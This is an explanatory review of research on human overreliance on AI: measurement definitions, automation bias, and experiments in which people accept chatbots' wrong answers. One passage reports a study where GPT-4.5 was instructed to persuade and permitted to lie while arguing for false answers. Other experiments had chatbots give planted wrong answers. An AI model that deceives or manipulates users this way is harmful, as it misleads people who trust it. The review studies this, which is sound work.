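# Why people rarely challenge generative AI, alone and in groups

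## What is overreliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The opposite error, underreliance, means rejecting output that is right. Much of the early research took place in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and studied reliance on alarms and flight computers. Later experiments mostly used predictive models, which output only a score or a category, such as "will reoffend". Since about 2022, attention has moved to generative AI, which produces text, speech, images or code on request. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) are the most familiar example.

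People may accept a wrong answer from an AI because they don't notice the error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that an LLM had invented six of the cases it cited. People may also notice or suspect an error and let it pass anyway. For example, an analyst might doubt a figure in an AI's summary but put it on a slide because the meeting starts in ten minutes.

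People who miss an AI's error and people who notice it but say nothing both let the wrong answer into the final decision, but the two failures need different evidence. To show that people failed to notice, a researcher has to know what they checked and what they believed afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), for instance, 36 people oversaw AI agents, systems that act on their own initiative within a task, as the agents wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected output, but when a defect caused no visible failure, they didn't gather the particular evidence needed to reveal it. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Urging such people to speak up would achieve little, because they had no objection to raise.

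To show that people noticed an AI's error but went along with it, a study must record their private opinion separately from what they say or submit. Social psychologists have long distinguished public compliance (going along outwardly) from private acceptance (actually changing one's mind). *Believed but Not Said* (2026) applies this distinction to discussions among AI agents, recording each agent's public stance and private answer at every turn. Many studies of people don't record both. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. At least one of those experiments measured only reliance, in a study of LLM advice about law-school admission questions. Such an experiment can count the errors people accepted but can't show which behaviour led people to accept them.

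Overreliance can also be partial, when people resist an AI's false claims but still trust it. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave some participants a helpful AI assistant and others an unhelpful one that argued for false claims. Without feedback on who was right, people resisted the false claims more than the true ones. Yet by the final trial, participants with the unhelpful assistant trusted it as much as the others trusted the helpful one. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

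### Counting accepted errors

Reliance is a behaviour, so researchers can count how often it happens. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person in a hurry may rely on a system they don't much trust. The three basic measures are fractions.

- Reliance = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers
- Overreliance = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers
- Underreliance = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

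Suppose someone answers 100 yes/no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. They follow the AI on 76 of those 80, and on 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. Their overreliance is 14/20, or 70%. Their underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question means giving the right one, so they answer 76 + 6 = 82 questions correctly.

That score is higher than the AI's own, even though the person accepted 70% of its mistakes. The overreliance figure covers only the 20 questions the AI got wrong, while the final score depends mostly on the other 80, so a person can have high overreliance and still score well. Someone who rejected every answer would have an overreliance of zero but get only 20 questions right. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that any test of catching AI errors also test whether people leave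 correct output alone.

Now suppose the same person, working unaided, would have got 8 of those 20 questions wrong. Then the AI added only 6 of the 14 errors. Unless researchers also measure how people do unaided, they can count the wrong answers people accepted but can't tell how many of those errors the AI caused.

This baseline problem can change what a result means. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline on questions the model got right. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, which seems too strong. On the questions the model got wrong, people who saw its answers did no worse than people with no help, so there is little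 sign that the AI added errors on balance.

### Stricter definitions

Researchers usually get a baseline by having people answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used some version of this two-step design. It lets researchers look only at the questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

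Two more assumptions about the example show what difference this makes. Working alone, the person would also have correctly answered 60 of the 80 questions the AI got right, and they never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Person's own answer | AI's answer | Questions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
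| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

The plain definition of overreliance combines the last two rows, giving 14 out of 20. The stricter definition, used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), counts only cases in which a person starts out right and switches to the AI's wrong answer, giving 6 out of 12, or 50%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the corresponding formulas. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of those 12 questions on which the person keeps their right answer (6/12, or 50%), and "relative AI reliance" is the share of the 20 questions in the second row on which the person switches to the AI's right answer (16/20, or 80%). The "switch fraction" is the share of all 32 disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer (22/32, or 69%).

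The denominator matters just as much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an overreliance rate of only 1.7% for teams answering questions with AI help. Its denominator is every occasion on which the humans started out correct. On many such occasions an AI will also be correct and can't mislead anyone, so including them lowers the rate. The same calculation gives the person in the worked example a rate of 6/72, or about 8%, instead of 70%.

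Researchers haven't settled on one definition, so "overreliance" can mean quite different things in different papers. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the plain definition, ten that used the stricter one, and two that tracked whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

The stricter version isolates influence better, but it has drawbacks. It ignores agreement, which can be harmful. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the team's rate of failing to adopt correct AI advice rose to 64.5%. The two-step design also makes people think before they see the AI's answer, which is not how most people use a chatbot. It is unclear how much that matters. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted re-arrest with help from a predictive model. Accuracy did not clearly differ between those who answered first and those who saw the model's recommendation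 straight away.

### When deferring is reasonable

Of the 32 disagreements in the table, the AI is right on 20 and the person on 12. If the person can't tell which are which, the best policy is to defer every time. This gives 80 correct answers, compared with 72 for ignoring the AI, but also an overreliance of 100%. So someone can get the worst possible score on the plain measure while acting sensibly on the information they have.

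*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the choice to follow an AI by the information the person had, not by whether the AI turned out to be wrong. Deferring is rational when, given that information, the AI is more likely than the person to be right about the particular question (more exactly, when following it has the higher expected payoff). The paper defines the reliance level as the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI and the person disagree. A person over-relies if that level is higher than an ideally rational decision-maker's would be, and under-relies if it is lower.

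Guo and colleagues then split a person's lost points into two parts. Someone who always knew whom to believe would defer on exactly 20 of the 32 disagreements and finish with 92 correct answers, missing only the eight questions that both the person and the AI get wrong. The person in the example deferred 22 times and finished with 82. A perfect chooser who also had to defer 22 times would finish with 90. So the person lost 2 points by deferring too often (reliance loss) and 8 by deferring on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). The framework expresses each loss as a share of the most that combining person and AI could add, here 92 − 80 = 12 points. The perfect chooser is an idealisation, because real questions rarely carry enough information to show who is right every time.

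Separating how often people defer to an AI from whether they defer on the right questions changes how some well-known results look. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI roughly as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations of the AI's answers made people over-rely. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people deferred more than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting human judgement, so deferring to it seems reasonable.

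A more recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), points to the same weakness. Participants saw different amounts of detail about the advice of a multi-modal AI, one that combines different kinds of data. Seeing more detail made them follow the advice more often but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The effect was almost exactly as if they had become more agreeable in general.

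All these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that the person accepts or rejects it at a specific moment. Conversations with a chatbot often meet neither condition. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reply may be partly correct, that its influence builds up over many turns, and that advice about a career or a relationship can't be checked against a correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final product, and whether people got the outcome they wanted. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried something like the first idea with 47 people who wrote about an O. Henry short story, with or without a suggestion from generative AI. They compared every text with the same AI suggestion, using texts by people who had never seen it as a baseline. Seeing a complete AI answer made people's writing more like it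 in wording and sentiment. But the researchers had removed any errors from the suggestions, so the study measured influence rather than overreliance.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contradicting information or one's own checks. The term comes from aviation research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished two kinds of error. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and in errors of commission, they follow a wrong instruction. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives an example of an error of commission. In simulated flights from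 Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire.

A laboratory experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, provided the baseline that such stories lack. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18, so the aid caused most of the misses. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. That figure has no baseline, because students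 without the aid had no instructions to follow. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

Skitka also tried to find out whether people overlook the contradicting evidence or see it and discount it. She gave 70 students a hypothetical emergency in which the flight computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other, and told them how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that errors of commission come from failing to look, which would make them examples of the first of the two behaviours, not noticing. The inference is reasonable, but the students were given the contradicting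 evidence instead of having to look for it, and they weren't flying a plane at the time.

Alongside this work, researchers studied underreliance. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished "misuse" of automation, meaning overreliance, from "disuse", meaning underreliance. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a human. Some of that reluctance persists with newer systems. In the group experiments in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt a partner's expression if they thought the partner was an AI.

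The two findings are compatible, because one person can show both tendencies in a single sitting. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. People who reject an AI's answers fairly often may therefore be rejecting correct ones.

### From one person to several

Nearly everything so far concerns one person using one machine, but people at work often make decisions together, and social psychology gives several reasons to think that being in a group changes behaviour. Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, because responsibility is spread among the members. It affects attention as well as physical effort. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

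Conformity means moving towards other people's views. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes the standard distinction between informational and normative influence, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955. Under informational influence, people conform because others seem to know better, and under normative influence, they conform because disagreeing risks rejection. Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous, is a failure of a whole group, in which members of a close-knit team value agreement so highly that they stop voicing doubts and examining alternatives.

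Whether people defer to an AI more when they share it with a group than when they use it alone is still an open question. A second person might catch an error that the first one missed, or might assume that the first one has already checked. A colleague's reaction could also make it easier or harder to challenge the AI, depending on whether the colleague is sceptical or approving. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) suggests that groups may have some trouble with this, as some pairs admitted holding back from interrupting a generative AI agent in their discussion.

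## How often do people working alone accept a wrong AI answer?

In recent experiments, people who asked a chatbot for help and got a wrong answer usually accepted it. In one from January 2026, they did so about 80% of the time. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the share of people who adopted a false answer recommended by an AI ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on how sure they were beforehand, whether they had seen the AI get earlier questions right or wrong, and whether it argued for its answer or just stated it.

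### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, got the 80% figure using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles to reduce the advantage of people who knew the originals.

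The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. A working chatbot (GPT-4o) appeared on the survey page for 238 of them, and the other 121 had none. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People could ignore the chatbot, question it at length or ask it about something else. They typed their own final answer.

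People with access to a chatbot opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was instructed to give the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people without a chatbot.

The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. Of every 100 puzzles with a planted wrong answer, people opened the chat on about 53 and followed its wrong answer on about 42. Many of those 42 answers would have been wrong anyway, because the planted error was the one people tend to make unaided. Without a chatbot, people missed 54 puzzles in 100, and with a misleading one, they missed 68 or 69. So the misleading chatbot added about 14 errors per 100 puzzles, equal to a third of the 42 wrong answers people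 followed.

Those 14 errors are an average over people who used the chatbot and people who didn't. If the chatbot made no difference to people who left it closed, accuracy must have dropped by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people opened it. The drop was similar in the second experiment, which had 485 participants. Among those with no time limit, the success rate was 47% on a puzzle that came without a chatbot. Those who also opened the chat at least twice solved 20% of the puzzles with planted errors.

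Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, to support their own reasoning. To measure the two, they pooled every case from their experiments in which someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. People followed the answer in 73.2% of these cases, which the researchers classed as surrender. People rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, which counted as offloading, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7.1%.

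The 73.2% figure reliably counts accepted errors, but it is a poor measure of how carefully people checked the answers. Someone who thinks hard about the bat-and-ball problem, settles on 10 cents and then opens the chat to confirm it would count as having surrendered. The two-step design, in which people answer before consulting the AI, would have separated such cases from real surrender.

People were not very good at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the second experiment, people with no time limit followed 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones. People with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less selective, but even without a time limit, the gap between right and wrong answers followed was only 5.7 percentage points.

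Having a chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and these ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been instructed to give right or wrong answers.

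In the first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, and people who did better on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) followed them less often. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less and did better on the puzzles with planted errors, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably more likely to reject a wrong answer. In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but when Shaw and Nave pooled their data, all three traits predicted whether people resisted wrong answers.

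The result for trust is the most consistent but hard to interpret, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after doing the puzzles. Relying on the chatbot may have led people to report more trust in it.

Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's in all three experiments and in an online sample of 81 people. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, though the same team ran every test with the same seven puzzles. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the test captures one specific kind of thinking and that they observed people in a single session. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called the experiments a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild". Shaw also said that surrender isn't always irrational, since AI can improve people's judgement in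 many settings.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong and did not measure whether people would rather have given no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

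The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing, so that a language model trained mostly on online text would tend to make something up. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had saved from it. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

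The last two experiments, with 843 and 853 people, differed mainly in whether people had to ask for the AI's answer. In both, the researchers paid some participants for accuracy. The table shows the share of questions that ended in each outcome. The share of wrong answers is calculated as the remainder.

| AI's answer | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32% | 28% | 41% |
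| On request | No | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| None | Yes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| On request | Yes | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| None | No | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Shown automatically | No | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| None | Yes | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Shown automatically | Yes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

(The first four rows come from one experiment and the last four from the other. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Right answers also fell, from 28% to 11% in the unpaid group that had to ask for the AI's advice, and from 27% to 7% in the unpaid group that saw it automatically. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, it would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, in favour of the AI's.

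The researchers did not count how many final answers matched the AI's, so there is no overreliance rate to compare with the 80% from the puzzles. The rate was probably very high among unpaid participants. Two of the 18 saved answers, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, overlapped with answers the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 11%. Unpaid participants scored close to that.

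People were more confident with AI but less accurate. In the third experiment, with 812 people, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while their share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Even people without AI declined to answer only 17% of the questions, about half as often as in the other experiments, so asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing.

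People said "I don't know" about as often whether they asked for the advice or were simply shown it. But unpaid participants who had to ask did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average, so nearly everyone saw nearly all the advice either way. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, and neither group could talk to the AI. It is therefore weak evidence about people who would normally ask an AI only now and then. It also does little to contradict Shaw's advice to researchers, in the interview with Dolan, that showing people an AI-generated answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live chatbot.

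The fall in "I don't know" answers appeared in all five experiments, so it is well replicated for these six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues expect it in any field where an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they say they haven't tested what happens when the AI is usually right.

They also argue that the fall can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. This seems mistaken, because as far as these participants could tell, the AI might have been as good on films as chatbots usually are. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, many of them may have been behaving reasonably. Still, the experiments do show that people passed on false answers with considerable confidence when they could have said nothing.

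The experiments also don't show how often people end up with wrong answers in ordinary use. That depends on how often people accept the AI's errors and on how often the AI is wrong, which the researchers set themselves. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments and almost always on the film questions. If a chatbot were instead wrong on 5% of questions and its users accepted 80% of its errors, 4% of their final answers would be errors they accepted from it. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others.

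### Paying people to be right

If people accept wrong answers because they have nothing at stake, a financial incentive to be right should help. Both teams tested this and found that it helped somewhat.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every puzzle they solved. They also found out straight away whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because participants got both or neither.

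Payment and feedback made people more accurate, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm done by a misleading chatbot. In the experiment, they raised accuracy on puzzles with a planted error from 30.7% to 45.5%. They also raised accuracy on the one puzzle that everyone solved without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The misleading chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback, and by about 19 with them. These figures are rough because each person solved only one puzzle unaided, and the increase from 12 to 19 could easily be chance.

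Marcoccia and colleagues used a stronger incentive, in which people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Answering therefore made money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment with payment, the researchers explained the rules once at the start, and people said "I don't know" no more often than unpaid participants did. When they included a reminder with every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people who could ask the AI, and from 32% to 41% among people who had no AI.

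Payment and access to AI seemed to affect "I don't know" answers separately, and AI had a much larger effect. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment, but none of the three experiments with payment supported this.

Based on the averages in the table, paid participants without AI would have lost roughly 3 or 4 cents over the six questions, while those with AI would have lost roughly 36 to 39 cents. They could have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time. Anyone who believed that the AI was right more than half the time had a reason to answer, but the results suggest that the prospect of losing money did little to weaken that belief.

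Payment made people less dependent on the AI. With reminders, they asked for its answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more questions right. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment still doubled their share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, so some of them must have seen the AI's answer and rejected it.

These participants may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But if payment had only sent people to a search engine, it should also have helped people who had no AI, and in the two experiments with reminders it did not. The payments were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger payments, or a threat to people's reputation, would have a greater effect. These experiments also can't settle what effect professional stakes would have.

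### After people have seen an AI fail

Participants in the film and puzzle experiments had little idea how reliable the AI was. In ordinary use, people gradually learn what a tool is good at, but this is difficult with generative AI because its failures don't follow a human pattern. A system may write a competent legal summary and then miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier". A failure on an easy task might damage people's faith in a tool more than a failure on a hard one.

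Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a Microsoft Research study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. For some participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, with as few as three boxes in a row, and for others on the most complex. Participants could see the intended diagram next to the tool's version, so they didn't have to detect hidden errors.

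The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. For each new diagram, they named the most they would pay to try, and a computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool. People do best under this procedure by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so a low bid indicates that they expect the tool to fail.

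People bid less after seeing more errors, with average bids of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. That is sensible, but the reaction looks weak, because bids fell by only 22% while the tool's success rate fell by 44%, from 90% to 50%. People who had seen just one error also bid well below 45 cents, which is what a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth on average. They may have doubted their ability to write good instructions for the tool, or disliked the risk of losing money.

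Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger effect, partly because in earlier research people gave lower estimates of a system's accuracy after it failed on easy items. They had treated 5 cents as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and they had enough data to show that an average difference that large was unlikely.

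Two results hint that difficulty matters after all. Easy errors lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers found this second result while exploring the data, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

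Anthis and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter more than whether a tool fails the way humans do. People readily rely on calculators, even though they are useless for anything but arithmetic. In this experiment, both patterns of failure were easy to spot. The researchers propose a follow-up with a pattern that is harder to learn, and say their experiment "raises more questions than it answers". The experiment also measured only people's willingness to use a tool, so someone who bids 21 cents instead of 27 might still accept whatever the tool produces.

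*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* directly tested whether an AI's past errors make people reject its next one. In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered science and logic questions and then received AI advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always gave the wrong answer to it. Some students talked with the AI, and others saw only its answer in a single line. The researchers told half the students the correct answer after each question.

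| Students who gave up their correct answer | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, told correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, not told | 38% | 48% |
| One-line advice, told correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line advice, not told | 19% | 16% |

These students all began with the right answer, so the figures fit the stricter definition of overreliance and avoid the baseline problem in the puzzle experiments. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the AI's record again made no clear difference (the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance). Students who did learn the correct answers became much harder to mislead if the AI had been wrong earlier, but easier to mislead if it had been right. They learned from the feedback how reliable the AI had been so far, which didn't help them when a previously reliable AI made a mistake.

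People accepted the AI's answer far more often on questions they were unsure about. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students were unsure about the final question, and about 89% adopted the AI's answer regardless of its record. It persuaded them about as often when its answer was false as when it was true. The 96% at the top of the range comes from students in the first experiment who had seen the AI proved right four times before it argued for a false answer to a question they were unsure about. There were only 24 of these students, so the figure is imprecise.

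All these conversations used GPT-4.5 with instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to lie. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer without such instructions may defend it less strongly when a user objects, so the rates from these conversations may be too high for everyday use. On the other hand, everyday users seldom see the correct answer right after each piece of advice. They mostly ask about things they don't know, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear.

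## Why do people stop checking what an AI gives them?

Checking an AI's answer takes time and usually finds no errors, so people may skip it to save effort. They may also trust the AI too much, mistake a well-written answer for a correct one, or become less willing to think hard after an AI has been doing the thinking for them. All four explanations could be true at once, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

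### The cost of checking

If the aim is to save time overall, checking an answer is worthwhile when

cost of checking < error rate × chance of catching an error × loss if an error gets through

Suppose 2% of an AI's summaries contain a serious error, and rereading a summary against its source catches half of these errors. If a missed error takes 60 minutes to fix, each reread saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, so a reread longer than 36 seconds takes more time than it saves. If the error takes 600 minutes to fix, a reread of up to 6 minutes is worthwhile.

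This rule makes it reasonable to let some errors through. If the AI improved until only 0.2% of its summaries were wrong, even a 600-minute loss would justify just 36 seconds of checking. A user might sensibly stop checking and miss every remaining error. Their work would still contain fewer errors than before, when 1% went unnoticed.

People can follow the rule and still check too little. They have to guess the error rate, and someone who guesses 0.5% when the true rate is 2% will spend at most a quarter of the time they should on checking. They may also count only their own losses. If a client would lose ten hours to an error but the author would lose only one, the author has a reason to spend 36 seconds on a check that should take more than six minutes.

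Few people would do this calculation before reading an email, but their behaviour may still roughly follow it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea, that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Earlier experiments had found that explaining an AI's answers didn't reduce overreliance, and some researchers concluded that overreliance was an unavoidable mental bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task.

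Across five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which wasn't generative, suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily trace the path themselves.

Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where it saved the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents per solved maze than when they earned one cent.

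In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. The experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort. But the mazes made checking unusually reliable, since anyone who followed the highlighted route would come to the wall. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such sign of the mistake.

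Checking an answer takes effort, and rejecting it may take further effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating errors that LLMs make on this kind of task. If participants thought a figure was wrong, half of them only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

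People who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures, as a cost-benefit account would predict, but they also rejected fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. According to the paper's abstract, the extra work reduced people's engagement and made them accept more errors, but this omits the drop in mistaken rejections. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making their judgements less accurate on balance.

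Beck and colleagues also can't tell whether these people looked less carefully or noticed errors and let them pass, because they didn't record people's private opinions. Participants had to do the extra work only if they marked a figure as wrong, so they could avoid it either by not looking closely or by seeing an error and clicking "correct" anyway.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, unlike the payments in the maze experiment. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so it was worth about 7.5 pence for the whole task, far less than 50 cents a maze. More effort might not have helped much with some of the tables either. People caught 82% of errors such as a mistaken digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In the earlier example with a 600-minute loss, it is worth spending nearly ten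 minutes on a check that catches 82% of errors, but less than four on one that catches 31%.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

People see less reason to check an AI's work when they expect it to be wrong less often. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct figures.

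Beck and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI before the task, so the task can't have produced those attitudes. In Shaw and Nave's research on cognitive surrender, the puzzles could have done so. Some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts could still explain Beck and colleagues' result.

Whether people check an AI's work may depend less on their view of AI in general than on their confidence in it for a particular task. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had used it for, giving 936 usable examples. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had done any critical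 thinking, which the researchers illustrated with examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code.

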